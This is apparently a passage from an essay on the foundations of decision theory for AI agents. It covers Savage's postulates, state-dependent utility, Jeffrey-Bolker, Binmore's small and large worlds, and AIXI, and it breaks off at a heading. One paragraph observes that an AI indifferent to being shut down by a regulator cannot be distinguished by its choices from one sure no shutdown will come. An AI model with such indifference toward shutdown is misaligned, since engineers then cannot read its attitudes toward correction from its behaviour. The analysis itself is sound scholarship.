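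So meeting one assumption makes the other harder to meet, as when splitting the heaters into two prizes required more imaginary acts. A consequence described in full has a fixed value but can occur in few states. One described thinly, such as a sum of money, can occur in many states, but its value isn't fixed.

Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, works out what happens to Smith's probabilities when the value of money varies. He considers four ways Smith might change if his wife died. In all four, x dollars are worth x to Smith if she lives.

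| If his wife dies, Smith | Value of x dollars to him then | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Becomes cautious | √x | P4 fails, and his bets give no consistent ranking of events |
| Renounces worldly goods | −x | P3 fails, and he bets as though her death were less probable than an impossible event |
| Stops caring about anything | The same for every x | All the postulates hold, and he bets as though her death had probability 0 |
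| Enjoys everything half as much | x/2 | All the postulates hold, and he bets as though her death were less probable than he believes |

In the last case, suppose Smith believes that his wife is as likely to live as to die, and that her death would halve the value of every prize to him. A bet that pays a prize normally worth x if she lives is then worth 0.5x to him, and a bet that pays the same prize if she dies is worth 0.25x. Savage's method therefore gives her survival a probability of 2/3. Changing the prize never makes Smith's choices inconsistent, as it did the purchasing agent's, because her death reduces the value of every prize by the same proportion.

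The mathematics resembles that of the pseudo-microcosm, but what follows from it is worse. Savage could say that Q was the wrong probability because he assumed that the grand world already had the right one, P. Here the states may already describe everything, so no larger world can supply the right answer. Take finitely many states for simplicity, and choose any positive number a(s) for each state s. Then replace the agent's probabilities and utilities with

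P′(s) = a(s)P(s) / Σ a(t)P(t) and u′(s, x) = u(x) / a(s),

where the sum runs over all states t. Every product of a probability and a utility changes by the same factor, so every preference stays as it was. Savage's theorem singles out the one probability that goes with a utility that is the same in all states, but the preferences don't show that this is the agent's real probability. Baccelli concludes that one can safely infer only that an event has a probability above zero if the agent's preferences depend on what happens in it.

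An AI can be indifferent in the same way as Smith when he stops caring. If the company's AI gives the same utility to every history in which a regulator shuts it down, it will give up nothing to improve what happens after a shutdown. It would behave the same way if it were certain that no shutdown would come, so an engineer who sees only its choices can't tell whether it is indifferent or overconfident.

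Baccelli argues that any complete solution must use something besides choices, such as preferences between hypothetical situations that the agent could never choose between. The ambiguity does little practical harm in an AI that stores explicit probabilities, since an engineer can read them, but it weakens the case for giving the AI those probabilities. The theorem is attractive because it derives definite beliefs from consistent preferences, but without state-independent utility it derives almost none.

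### 7.6 trillion acts

Suppose that constant acts exist and that each consequence has the same utility in every state. P1 still requires the agent to rank every function from states to consequences. In *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) use an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg to show how many functions this can involve. One urn holds 50 black and 50 red balls, and another holds 100 balls that are black or red in unknown proportions. A person may bet on either color from either urn, which makes four acts. A state must determine the result of every bet, so it specifies the color drawn from each urn, which makes four states. With two outcomes, winning or losing, there are 16 functions from states to outcomes. P1 requires the person to rank all 16, though only four bets are on offer.

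A state that specifies the outcome of each option is a function from options to outcomes. With n options and k outcomes, there are kⁿ states and k^(kⁿ) conceivable acts. If the company's AI has three options and three possible outcomes (profit, stagnation and bankruptcy), there are 3³ = 27 states and 3²⁷ = 7,625,597,484,987 conceivable acts. A fourth option raises the number of states to 81 and the number of acts to about 4 × 10³⁸.

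Only three of the 7.6 trillion acts are real options, and most of the others make little sense. In one of the 27 states, for example, all three options lead to profit, yet two thirds of the acts yield stagnation or bankruptcy there. Only about 191 million acts, or one in 40,000, assign every state an outcome that at least one option would produce there. In *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty*, Schipper discusses three ways of dealing with incoherent acts and finds all three unsatisfactory, because each limits what choice experiments can reveal about beliefs.

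Nobody could observe the whole ranking. Even the most efficient sorting method would need more than 300 trillion comparisons, which would take about ten years at a million a second. The larger obstacle is that once the AI takes option A, it learns what A leads to but never learns for certain what B and C would have led to. It can therefore narrow the 27 states only to nine. Nobody can settle a bet that pays out if A succeeds and B would have failed, so nobody can observe a real choice between such bets. Gilboa and colleagues make the same point about the urns, since the person sees a ball from only one of them. In *States and Contingencies*, Gilboa, Minardi and colleagues (2020) warn more generally that defining states to resolve all uncertainty can undermine our ability to observe preferences.

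Training has the same problem. To reward the AI for choosing correctly between two imaginary acts, an engineer would have to know which of the 27 states is the true one. A simulator can help, because the engineer can run all three options from the same starting point. But an AI with an unrestricted task will face situations that nobody can simulate reliably. Its preferences about most conceivable acts will then depend on how it generalizes from other choices.

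Instead of listing preferences, an engineer could write down 26 probabilities and one utility. The last probability follows from the rest, and the other two utilities can be set arbitrarily to fix the scale. A program could then instantly compare any two of the 7.6 trillion acts. But the preferences would then be derived from these numbers, so the engineer couldn't also use the preferences to justify choosing them.

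Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2007) ask where such numbers could come from in *Rationality of Belief*. They imagine someone who has tossed one coin a thousand times and seen 500 heads, and who knows nothing about a second coin. Symmetry suggests a probability of one half for both, but only the first figure is supported by evidence from tosses. Symmetry doesn't help with a question such as whether war is coming, because people know too much about war and peace to treat them as equally likely, but too little to derive a probability from statistics.

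In their 2009 paper, Gilboa and colleagues therefore question whether a rational agent should always satisfy the postulates when the states are constructed to cover everything. The agent could leave some acts unranked and fall back on a default, such as not starting a war. Or it could judge each act by its worst case, which violates P2. They admit that neither policy is perfectly rational, but they think the same is true of adopting arbitrary probabilities. They also argue that P2 is less compelling when the states are artificial. For example, to show that a person who always prefers to bet on the known urn violates P2, one has to appeal to the event that the two urns would yield different colors, which the person will never observe.

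An agent that gives up some of Savage's postulates can still have a looser numerical description. In *Great Expectations. Part I*, Chu and Halpern replace probability, utility, addition and multiplication with more general counterparts. They prove that any preferences among acts with finitely many consequences, even irrational ones, can be represented as maximizing a generalized expected utility, so the existence of such a representation alone tells us little about the agent. Each of Savage's postulates corresponds to a constraint on the representation, and a designer can impose only the constraints that suit the case. Chu and Halpern suggest, for example, that a set of probability measures may describe a software agent's information better than a single measure does.

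### A world that predicts the agent

Savage gives each state a single probability, whatever the agent does. But an agent's choice often affects events. For example, a competitor may cut its prices because the company's AI did. Treating states as functions from options to outcomes handles this case. "The competitor will cut its prices if we do and hold them if we don't" describes one state, and the AI's choice doesn't affect whether that description is true. This approach requires the engineer to accept the trillions of conceivable acts.

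Prediction causes a different problem. Suppose a supplier ran a copy of the AI's program last night to forecast whether the AI would make a voluntary payment of 1 unit today. The supplier shipped goods worth 10 units if the copy paid, and nothing otherwise. Nine out of ten forecasts are correct, whichever option the AI takes. The AI has to choose before it learns whether the goods were shipped.

Paying can't change whether the goods have already left. If p is the probability that they have, the AI expects 10p − 1 units from paying and 10p from keeping its money, so under Savage's rule it should keep the money for any fixed p. But the AI's choice is evidence about what its copy did. If it pays, it should put the probability that the goods have left at 0.9, so it expects 8 units. If it keeps its money, it should put that probability at 0.1, so it expects 1 unit.

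The engineer could also use different states, "the forecast is right" and "the forecast is wrong". Their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 whatever the AI does. Paying then yields 9 units or −1, and keeping the money yields 0 or 10. The expected values are again 8 and 1, so Savage's rule now recommends paying. Both tables describe the same facts, and Savage's postulates don't determine which one to use.

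The example is a version of Newcomb's problem, which philosophers have argued about since 1969. Causal decision theorists think the AI should keep the money, because paying can't cause the goods to have left. They would reject the second table, because whether the forecast is right depends on what the AI does now. They may be right, but their view adds a principle about causation to Savage's theory.

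The problem is worse if each state is a complete history of the world, because that history includes what the AI does. Each state then already fixes the AI's choice, so we can't ask what another act would yield in that state without supposing an act that the state rules out.

### Ranking propositions instead of acts

The main alternative to Savage's theory drops the separation between acts, states and consequences. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey set it out in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), and the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved its representation theorem. In the Jeffrey-Bolker theory, an agent ranks propositions, such as "the city floods", "the AI signs the lease" or "the company goes bankrupt". It prefers X to Y if it would rather learn that X is true than that Y is. An act is a proposition that the agent can make true.

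Each possible proposition X has a probability P(X) and a desirability D(X). If X and Y can't both be true, then

D(X or Y) = [P(X)D(X) + P(Y)D(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)].

The desirability of a proposition is thus an average over the ways it could be true. Suppose the city floods with probability 0.2 if the AI signs the lease. If signing has a desirability of −5 with a flood and 5 without one, its overall desirability is 0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × 5 = 3.

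Jeffrey's theory requires no constant acts. "The city is flooded and dry" is impossible, so the agent doesn't have to rank it. Value can also vary with the circumstances, because desirability belongs to a whole proposition, such as "Smith wins a hundred dollars and his wife dies". Events don't have to be independent of acts either, which Titelbaum's chapter *Decision Theory* hails as the theory's improvement on Savage's. When the AI evaluates the payment to the supplier, it uses the probability that the goods have left given that it pays, and gets 8 units against 1.

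There are also fewer items to rank. With three options and three outcomes, the simplest Jeffrey-Bolker model has nine possible worlds, one for each pair of an option and an outcome. These form 2⁹ − 1 = 511 possible propositions, compared with Savage's 7.6 trillion acts. But the full theorem needs infinitely many propositions, because Bolker assumes that any possible proposition can be divided into narrower ones. He also assumes that the agent's ranking of possible propositions is complete and transitive. When two propositions are incompatible and one is better, "one or the other" must rank between them. Another condition concerns a test of whether two equally desirable propositions are equally probable. The test joins a third proposition, better or worse than both, to each of them with "or" and checks whether the two combinations are equally desirable. The condition requires the same result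 whichever third proposition is used. The last assumption is a continuity condition.

The probabilities in this theory are less unique than those that Savage claimed. If P and D fit the agent's preferences, then so do

P′(X) = P(X)[cD(X) + d] and D′(X) = [aD(X) + b] / [cD(X) + d],

as long as ad − bc is positive, cD(X) + d is positive for every possible X, and P′ gives a certain proposition the probability 1. For example, let a flood and no flood each have a probability of 0.5, with desirabilities of −1 and 1. Set a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1, and suppose nothing possible has a desirability of −2 or less. The flood now has a probability of 0.25 and a desirability of −2, and no flood has a probability of 0.75 and a desirability of 2/3. The overall average is still 0, and the ranking of all propositions is unchanged. The AI's preferences therefore don't settle whether it considers a flood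 as probable as no flood or only a third as probable.

This ambiguity disappears if desirability has neither an upper nor a lower limit, because c must then be zero. (Savage's postulates imply that utility is bounded.) When the ambiguity remains, it is still smaller than the one Baccelli finds in Savage's theory, where one can reweight every state separately. In the Jeffrey-Bolker theory, the change in a proposition's probability depends only on its desirability, through the formula above. An engineer could remove the ambiguity by also asking the AI which propositions it thinks more probable, but would then be relying on more than its preferences.

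Gaifman and Liu think that the Jeffrey-Bolker theory has serious problems of its own. The best known is its advice in cases like the supplier's, where causal decision theorists object that it recommends paying only because paying would be good news about something the AI can no longer affect. The AI also needs probabilities for its own acts. If it is certain that it won't sign the lease, it has no probability for a flood given that it signs, so it can't compare signing with not signing. Bolker's ranking also has to be complete, so an AI with no sensible way to rank acts whose results it can't picture will have the same trouble ranking propositions.

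### Demski's case against utility functions

An agent that ranks propositions directly may not need a utility function over complete histories. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, argues for this view in "An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions" (2020). He calls his argument orthodox because it stays close to expected utility theory. He argues against what he calls reductive utility, the view that an agent's possible worlds are complete physical configurations of the universe and its utility is a computable function of those worlds. Demski would instead have the agent assign expected utilities to events, as in the Jeffrey-Bolker theory, and these events need not be sets of complete worlds. An agent could then care about friends or furniture without first describing them in terms of particles.

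In one of his arguments, an agent gets a utility of 1 if someone ever presses a button and 0 if nobody does. No program that reads the history of the world day by day can compute this utility in every case, because after any number of days without a press, somebody may still press the button later. But the agent can still have an expected utility that is computable. Suppose it assigns probability 1/2 to the button never being pressed and 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ to a first press on day n. After n days without a press, its expected utility is 1/(2ⁿ + 1), which is 1/3 after one day and 1/9 after three. The agent can calculate this each day without evaluating a complete history.

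Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, reviewed the post and thought its case for the Jeffrey-Bolker theory weak. She agreed that an AI may have to revise its account of what the world is made of, and that a utility function defined over one physical theory handles this badly. But she objected that the Jeffrey-Bolker theory doesn't specify the language in which the AI expresses its propositions, or how observations should change their desirabilities. She pointed to her own work as a theory that addresses the problem and keeps a utility function. She also doubted that anyone needs utilities that no program can compute, and asked how often a program could still compute the expectations of such a utility. The button is a favorable case, because a simple formula gives the probability of a press on each day.

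Demski's proposal also departs less from utility functions than its title suggests. Given some technical conditions, chiefly that probabilities add up over infinite sequences of events, a standard theorem of measure theory lets us construct a utility function from the desirabilities of propositions. This function is defined over points that serve as complete worlds. The AI would never have to compute or even represent this function. But it would still need a desirability for every proposition it might have to consider, and the theory doesn't provide desirabilities for propositions the AI has never formulated.

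## Binmore's case for confining the theory to small worlds

Savage and Jeffrey both describe an agent that already has a complete set of attitudes, and neither explains how the agent should form them. The game theorist Ken Binmore thinks this gap limits where Savage's theory applies. In *Rational Decisions in Large Worlds*, Binmore (2007) calls a world small if you can always think through the possible consequences of your choices before you act, and large if you cannot plan for some situations until they arise. He holds that Savage's theory is valid only in small worlds. In *Rational Decisions*, Binmore (2008) counts scientific discovery and macroeconomics among the large worlds, and an AI that has to raise a company's value over ten years would have to deal with both.

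A large world is any problem whose possibilities the agent can't survey in advance, so whether the agent has probabilities for it is the point in dispute. Savage's grand world is different, because he supposed that the agent already had probabilities for it.

### Consistency and accuracy

The fullest version of the argument is in Binmore's *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017). It starts from the observation that Savage's postulates require an agent's choices to be consistent with one another but allow its beliefs to be wrong. Binmore imagines a gambler, Alice, who feels lucky and bets at roulette accordingly. If her bets satisfy the postulates, she has a probability for each place the ball might land, and these probabilities may differ from the wheel's known frequencies. Under Savage's theory, they are as acceptable as those of someone who bets according to the frequencies.

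Scientists sometimes put accuracy ahead of consistency. Quantum theory and relativity contradict each other where they overlap, but physicists keep both because each predicts accurately in its own domain. They would like a single consistent theory, but they won't give up good predictions to get one. Binmore concludes that a full account of rationality would have to weigh consistency against accuracy, whereas Savage's postulates address only consistency.

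Binmore slightly overstates the separation between consistency and accuracy. Making beliefs consistent can remove some avoidable error, though it can still leave an agent badly wrong. A forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.7 and no rain a probability of 0.5 is inconsistent, because the two should add up to 1. We can score each forecast by its squared distance from the truth, counting what happens as 1 and what doesn't as 0. The total error is then 0.34 if it rains and 0.74 if it stays dry. Changing the forecasts to 0.6 and 0.4 reduces the error to 0.32 or 0.72, so the revision helps either way. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that inconsistent forecasts can always be improved like this. But forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 are also consistent, and their error if it rains is 1.62.

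### How an agent earns its prior

An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it holds before new evidence arrives. Binmore uses an episode from Savage's life to explain where a prior should come from. In Paris, the economist Maurice Allais asked Savage to make some hypothetical choices, and Savage's answers violated his own postulates. Savage then revised his answers until they satisfied the postulates. Binmore thinks an agent should revise all its beliefs in this way, a process he calls massaging. The agent should imagine each body of evidence it might one day have, ask what it would then believe, and adjust these judgments until they are consistent with one another.

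For example, a manager wonders whether a competitor will launch a rival product this year. Her first guess is 0.3. She imagines learning that the competitor has hired a large team of engineers, and finds that she would raise the figure to 0.8. If she learned that it hadn't, she would say 0.2. She considers the hiring as likely as not. These answers don't fit together, because the average of 0.8 and 0.2 is 0.5 and her guess was 0.3. On reflection, she decides that firms hire engineers for many reasons and that she had overestimated the chance of the hiring. She settles on 0.6 if the competitor hires and 0.1 if it doesn't, with a probability of 0.4 that it hires. Now the figures agree, since 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.3. Together they give her a prior:

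| | Competitor hires | Competitor doesn't hire |
|---|---|---|
| Launches the product | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Doesn't launch it | 0.16 | 0.54 |

If the competitor then hires the engineers, the manager applies Bayes' rule by dividing 0.24 by 0.40, which gives 0.6. She had already chosen that figure while arguing with herself, and that was when the learning took place. Binmore therefore describes Bayes' rule as a book-keeping tool that saves the agent from remembering every judgment it made in advance.

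Many Bayesians go in the opposite direction, starting with a prior and calculating from it what to believe after each piece of evidence. Binmore asks where they get the prior. One common answer is to imagine an agent that knows nothing and to give equal probabilities to possibilities it has no reason to distinguish. The result depends on how one lists the possibilities. If a regulator will either approve or refuse a product, refusal gets a probability of one half. If the list separates refusal over safety from refusal over price, the two refusals together get two thirds. Binmore points out that an agent that knew nothing about how likely the states were could hardly be certain that it had the right list of states.

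Another answer is that the prior hardly matters because evidence will correct it. Suppose an agent starts with odds of a million to one against the true hypothesis, and each day receives independent evidence that is twice as likely if that hypothesis is true as if it is false. After twenty days the odds are about even. Binmore accepts the theorems behind this answer when there is a true distribution to learn, but they assume a finite set of states, each with a probability above zero. If an agent gave the true hypothesis zero probability, no amount of evidence would correct the mistake. An AI may also have to make an irreversible decision before it has enough evidence to correct its prior.

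### When the survey can't be finished

The manager imagined the answers to a single question. With twenty yes-or-no questions, where each answer may be yes, no or unavailable, she has 3²⁰ bodies of evidence to consider, or about 3.5 billion. With three hundred questions, she has about 10¹⁴³. She will have to examine likely events closely and unlikely ones hardly at all, so an unlikely event may catch her unprepared. Binmore calls such surprises black swan events, a name he takes from the writer Nassim Taleb, and gives the credit crunch of 2007–2008 as an example.

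Suppose a bank in 2006 thinks only briefly about a nationwide fall in house prices. It distinguishes two cases, giving a probability of 0.009 to a fall in which the losses stay with mortgage lenders and 0.001 to one in which banks everywhere stop lending to one another. When prices fall, Bayes' rule raises both probabilities but keeps their ratio at nine to one. The bank, now alarmed, reads through contracts that have been in its files for years, works out who owes what to whom, and concludes that the second case is more likely, even though its only new information from outside is that prices fell.

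This reversal would be irrational for an agent that had thought everything through beforehand, but the bank had barely considered its figure of nine to one and would be foolish to keep to it just to be consistent. Savage justified the usual rule for conditional probabilities with the sure-thing principle, P2, which links what an agent prefers after an event to what it prefers now. Binmore argues that this link is reasonable only if the agent considered the event when it formed its present preferences. In a large world the agent can't have considered every event, so the justification no longer holds.

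Binmore compares this to geometry. Euclid's postulates imply that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, and Greek geometers who measured triangles on the ground would have found very nearly that total. On a triangle with sides of one kilometer, the curvature of the earth adds less than a millionth of a degree. But a triangle with corners at the North Pole and at two points on the equator, a quarter of the way around the earth from each other, has three right angles, which add up to 270 degrees. Euclid's proofs are still valid, but his parallel postulate, which Binmore likens to P2, is false on the earth's surface, and someone who measured only fields would not notice.

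The comparison explains how a theory can work very well in small problems and fail in large ones, but it doesn't establish that Savage's theory does fail. A surveyor can check the geometry by measuring the angles of a large triangle, but Savage's postulates are standards for choice, and no measurement can show whether P2 is the right standard. Geometers also have a formula for the error, which grows in proportion to the triangle's area, while Binmore has no such formula for decisions. He acknowledges that large worlds would first have to be sorted into kinds, each with its own suitable decision theory, and he has proposed a modest extension of Savage's theory for an agent that has just met a black swan.

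Binmore is also less hostile to Bayesian methods than his comparisons with flat-earthers suggest. Weymark (2021), in *Vaihinger's Fictionalism Meets Binmore's Knowledge-as-Commitment*, quotes him calling himself "a Bayesian who does not believe in Bayesianism". Binmore does not object when a statistician uses a prior because similar priors have worked well in similar problems. The bakery's software could have such a prior, based on years of Saturdays. The company's AI has no comparable series of cases, at least if its task is to guide one firm through ten years that nobody has lived through.

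### What Savage called ridiculous

Binmore often appeals to Savage's authority. He writes that Savage thought it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply the theory outside a small world, and that Savage was referring to the process of massaging beliefs. Both expressions appear on page 16 of *The Foundations of Statistics*, but in a slightly different context. Savage called it utterly ridiculous to decide, here and now, on one detailed policy for the whole of one's life, and he called the principle "Look before you leap" preposterous if carried to extremes. He is discussing the choice of policies on that page and doesn't mention revising beliefs. Weymark likewise finds that Savage didn't specify where an agent's beliefs come from. Weymark treats the back-and-forth method as Binmore's own, though similar in spirit to the reflection Savage recommended to people who found themselves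 violating the postulates.

Binmore reads the restriction as a limit on where the postulates are valid, so an agent in a large world has no obligation to satisfy them. One could instead read it as a limit on what people can carry out. The postulates would then describe ideal choice everywhere, and we would use small worlds because we can't manage anything bigger.

Most of what Savage wrote fits the second reading better. He called the life plan ridiculous because the task is "not even remotely resembled by human possibility", and he explicitly set aside a different reason, that one might come to regret the plan. He allowed that looking before leaping can take too much time or cost too much, but in the same passage he defended the principle as the proper subject of the rest of the book. In section 5.5 he wrote that the idea of a single decision about how to live had guided his whole argument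 up to that point. He replied in a footnote there to the objection that newborn babies can't choose a policy for life, saying that anyone who ever became mature enough to choose one would be "a person to whom the concept could be literally applied".

The first reading also has some support. If Savage was right to doubt that anyone could precisely define the all-inclusive set of states, there is no definite set of acts for an agent to rank as P1 requires, however capable the agent. He also described his use of the grand world as tongue in cheek. In Probability Management's *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), his son interprets him as meaning that the axiomatic approach gives optimal choices only in small worlds, which confirms the restriction but does not give the reason for it.

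Binmore's account of the second half of Savage's book is harder to accept. In a longer abstract of his 2007 paper, titled *Making decisions in large worlds*, he describes it as an attempt to develop different ideas for use in large worlds. But in the preface to the 1972 edition, Savage says he had hoped to use personal probability to justify the popular methods of statisticians who equate probability with long-run frequency. For one method after another, he had to admit that he had found no justification.

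Savage and Binmore also disagree about chess. Savage thought it was beyond human power to plan a game of chess, or even a picnic, by "Look before you leap", even after reducing the states and acts as far as was reasonable. Binmore counts any game as a small world almost by definition. Savage was thinking about how much work the planning takes, while Binmore was thinking about whether the rules settle in advance what can happen. Bloch (2007), in *Comment on "Making Decisions in Large Worlds" by Ken Binmore*, remarks that Savage's distinction is hardly formal or precise, and describes a small world as one where the decision-maker understands all the contingencies. That description covers chess but probably not a picnic.

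A problem with few states can also be a large world. In one of Ellsberg's experiments, an urn holds 10 red balls and 20 that are black or white in unknown proportions, and most people avoid bets with unknown odds in a way that expected utility can't explain. Binmore suggests that the usual presentation puts them in a large world, because they may suspect the experimenter of manipulating the draw. When he and two colleagues used a small-world setting in 2012, they found very little of this aversion. He admits that even then, the theory predicts choices reasonably well only if researchers also screen out people who fail some test of rationality. These experiments somewhat support his distinction as an account of behavior, but they can't establish how an agent ought to choose.

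### Small worlds as constructions

Binmore treats a small world as a situation that the agent can survey completely. Shafer sees small worlds as frameworks that people construct, and he thinks people construct their preferences too, rather than already having a full set for someone to discover.

This affects a common defense of Savage. Psychologists have often observed people violating the postulates, and defenders reply that these findings are irrelevant because the postulates concern how people should choose. Shafer thinks this defense fails because Savage's argument for the standard relies on assumptions about people that experiments have refuted. For instance, if someone has no preference between two acts until a questioner frames the choice, it is hard to accuse them of going against a preference they already had.

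Shafer and Binmore agree that judgment comes before the mathematics. Binmore thinks that once his manager has finished adjusting her beliefs in a small world, the resulting prior is hers and she should act on it. Shafer would say that she has only an argument by analogy, and that another argument may still be more convincing. On Shafer's view, the engineers who choose the states and consequences for an AI are making part of the case for its decision, and Savage's theorem can't justify that part.

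### The theory as an ideal

An orthodox Bayesian can accept that nobody finishes the survey but deny that this matters. Nobody can check all their beliefs for logical contradictions either, yet a contradiction is still a fault. On this view, the postulates describe an ideal, and using a small world is a practical way to pursue it. The philosopher James Joyce develops this idea in a 1999 book, which Weymark discusses. Joyce proposes that an agent's attitudes in a small world are its best estimates of the attitudes it would have in the grand world. When it chooses an act, it commits to the view that it would approve of the act given its fully considered beliefs and desires.

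This reply fits Savage's text well, and it gives the bank a reason to reconsider after prices fall. The bank's old figures were only estimates of what it would believe after full consideration, and now it has a better estimate. This considerably weakens Binmore's example, because the change of mind can count as correcting an earlier mistake, and an agent that hadn't made that mistake would have followed Bayes' rule all along.

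But "what I would believe after full consideration" may not have a single answer to estimate, because the postulates allow two agents with the same evidence to end up with different priors. The answer may depend on which imagined evidence the agent considers first, or on which judgment it gives up when two conflict. The manager could have restored consistency by keeping 0.8, 0.2 and even odds on the hiring, and raising her first guess to 0.5. In a small world she can at least finish the process and see which beliefs she reaches. The more the outcome depends on concepts she doesn't have yet, the less it means to say that her present figures approximate it.

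Getting closer to the ideal isn't always an improvement, either. A physicist who insisted on consistency today would have to abandon one of two very successful theories. A machine that satisfied every postulate within a poor model could do worse than one that kept several conflicting models and used each where it had worked. For Binmore, knowing a model means acting as though it can't be wrong. When the agent can no longer do this in light of the data, it switches to another model and freely admits to being inconsistent. Joyce's agent treats its small world only as an estimate, so it doesn't have to pretend that its model can't be wrong.

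*Are rational actor models rational outside small worlds* contrasts a manufacturer of tin cans with the designer of an aircraft's flight control system. The manufacturer can safely claim that no other design uses less tin. The aircraft designer faces conditions so complex and uncertain that a best design may not exist, or at least the claim to have found it may not be valid. If no best response exists, there is no ideal to approximate. The orthodox Bayesian would answer that the states should also record uncertainty about the operating conditions, so the dispute is again about whether anyone can write those states down.

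### What more computation would change

If the restriction only reflects what people can carry out, it should loosen as machines improve. An AI with enough computing power would then be the mature person in Savage's footnote. Computation answers part of Binmore's argument. It would have helped the bank, which failed to work out the implications of contracts it already had. It also helps with chess, where the rules fix every possible position, although no machine could list every game. The manager considered only two imagined reports, but an AI could consider millions, compare its answers and correct them.

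The AI would still need judgments to correct. If it calculates every answer from one stored prior, the answers will agree automatically, and checking them is pointless. They have to come from somewhere else, as the manager's came from experience. A trained model's separate responses to many hypothetical cases might serve, but even with unlimited computing power, making them agree would not remove an error they all shared, such as Alice's feeling that she is lucky.

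Binmore denies that more computing power would eliminate black swans. He writes that experts would doubtless have done better before the credit crunch if they had tried harder, but that large worlds by their nature exhaust our capacity to explore them. This is partly true by definition, because he calls a world large when the agent can't survey it. Some of these worlds will be small for a faster agent. He needs a further argument to show that some would stay large for any machine, and his text contains the beginnings of two.

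One difficulty concerns other agents. Binmore notes that the undecidability of certain mathematical propositions sometimes matters in game theory, even for a player who can do every possible calculation instantly and without using any resources. A simpler difficulty arises when two companies' AIs each try to choose by first simulating the other in full. Each simulation contains a simulation of the simulator, so neither finishes, even if both companies double their computing power. An AI whose competitors, suppliers and regulators also use AI will meet this problem more often than a person would, because the world it has to model grows along with its abilities.

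The other concerns concepts. Binmore points out that nobody thinks Isaac Newton should have explored the possibility that speeds close to that of light don't simply add up, or that a photon might be in two places at once. The photon example supports him more strongly than the one about speeds. The correct formula for combining speeds uses only arithmetic that Newton knew, so a machine that searched through enough alternatives to simple addition would have found it. But in Newton's description of the world, every particle has one position at each moment, so none of the possible states has a photon in two places at once. No amount of calculation over those states would give that possibility a probability above zero. The machine would have to start with a richer set of states, and the boldest proposal of this kind is a universal prior, which gives some probability to every hypothesis that a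 computer program can express.

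## Whether an AI can start from a model that leaves nothing out

A prior over all computer programs would include the possibilities that Newton's states left out, because programs can express the predictions of quantum theory and any other rule precise enough for a computer to follow. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed such a prior in 1964, and in 2000 the AI researcher Marcus Hutter used it to define an ideal agent called AIXI. If an AI could start from this prior, perhaps nobody would have to choose a small world for it.

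### Solomonoff's prior and AIXI

A prior can be defined using a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program, with each bit of its program chosen by a coin toss. A given program of ℓ bits has probability 2^(−ℓ), so a 10-bit program is 1,024 times as probable as a 20-bit one. The prior probability of a series of observations is the probability that the machine prints it. Programs may use further coin tosses as they run, so the prior also covers processes that involve chance.

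This prior is very good at prediction. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter shows that if a computable process generates the data, the expected squared errors in the predicted probabilities add up to a finite total, however long the series. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain a related guarantee by comparing hypotheses to experts. The loss on each prediction is log(1/p), where p is the probability given to what happened. The agent's total loss exceeds an expert's by at most log(1/π), where π is the expert's prior probability. For an expert that is a program of 1,000 bits, the excess is at most 1,000 bits, which averages a thousandth of a bit per prediction over a million predictions.

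AIXI uses the prior to choose actions. At each step it takes an action a, then receives an observation o and a numerical reward r. If it is now at step k and plans as far as step m, it chooses

aₖ = arg max Σ … max Σ (rₖ + … + rₘ) · w,

where w = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), summed over every program q that prints o₁r₁…oₘrₘ when given the actions a₁…aₘ.

Here ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits. Each maximum is taken over one action, from aₖ to aₘ in turn, and the sum after it covers the observations and rewards that may follow. A program that contradicts what AIXI has already seen contributes nothing to w. The sums average the future reward over the remaining programs, and the later maxima reflect the assumption that AIXI will keep choosing as well as it can. AIXI thus follows "Look before you leap" in full, up to step m.

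Suppose that only two programs still fit the company's records (in reality there would be infinitely many). Under the first, which is 10 bits long, opening a factory brings a reward of 5. Under the second, which is 12 bits long, it brings nothing. Not opening the factory brings 3 in either case. The first program gets four times the weight of the second, so opening the factory has an expected reward of 0.8 × 5 = 4, and AIXI opens it. In another programming language, the first program might still take 10 bits but the second only 9. The first program's probability would then fall to 1/3 and the expected reward to about 1.7, so AIXI wouldn't open the factory.

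Hutter claims in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) that AIXI is essentially uniquely defined, whereas Bayesian statistics leaves the choice of prior open. He has a point, because changing the programming language changes the length of the shortest program for any series by at most a fixed number of bits, which enough evidence will outweigh. But that number may be large, and the company may have to decide about the factory before it has enough evidence. Binmore's question of where a prior comes from then becomes the question of which programming language to use.

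Savage's theorem doesn't help to choose a universal prior, because Hutter doesn't derive the prior from preferences. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, he puts the universal prior in place of the unknown true one. Strictly speaking, the universal prior violates P6, because it gives every computable series of observations a probability above zero, and one can't divide a single series into less probable parts. Adding an independent coin to the states repairs this, as it did for the omelet.

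### What AIXI achieves

AIXI's main guarantee is that no agent earns more reward on average over all computable environments, weighted by the prior. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists the assumptions behind it: the environment is computable, the prior is Solomonoff's, and the designer has fixed a time horizon or a way of discounting later rewards. Demski and Garrabrant call the guarantee fairly trivial, since AIXI is by definition the agent that maximizes this average.

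A company would rather know that its AI will do well in the one environment it actually faces. *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2007), a history of the field, describes a result of this kind for an agent with a mixed prior. The agent's average reward approaches that of an agent that knew the true environment from the start, provided that a single policy could do this in every environment the prior covers.

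No policy can do well in all computable environments. Suppose two environments each have a left and a right door that lock behind anyone who goes through. In one environment, the left door leads to lasting reward and the right door to none, and in the other the rewards are reversed. Whichever door a policy takes first, it fails permanently in one of the environments. The company's AI makes a similarly irreversible choice whenever it sells a patent or publishes a secret.

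### Why the agent is missing from its own list

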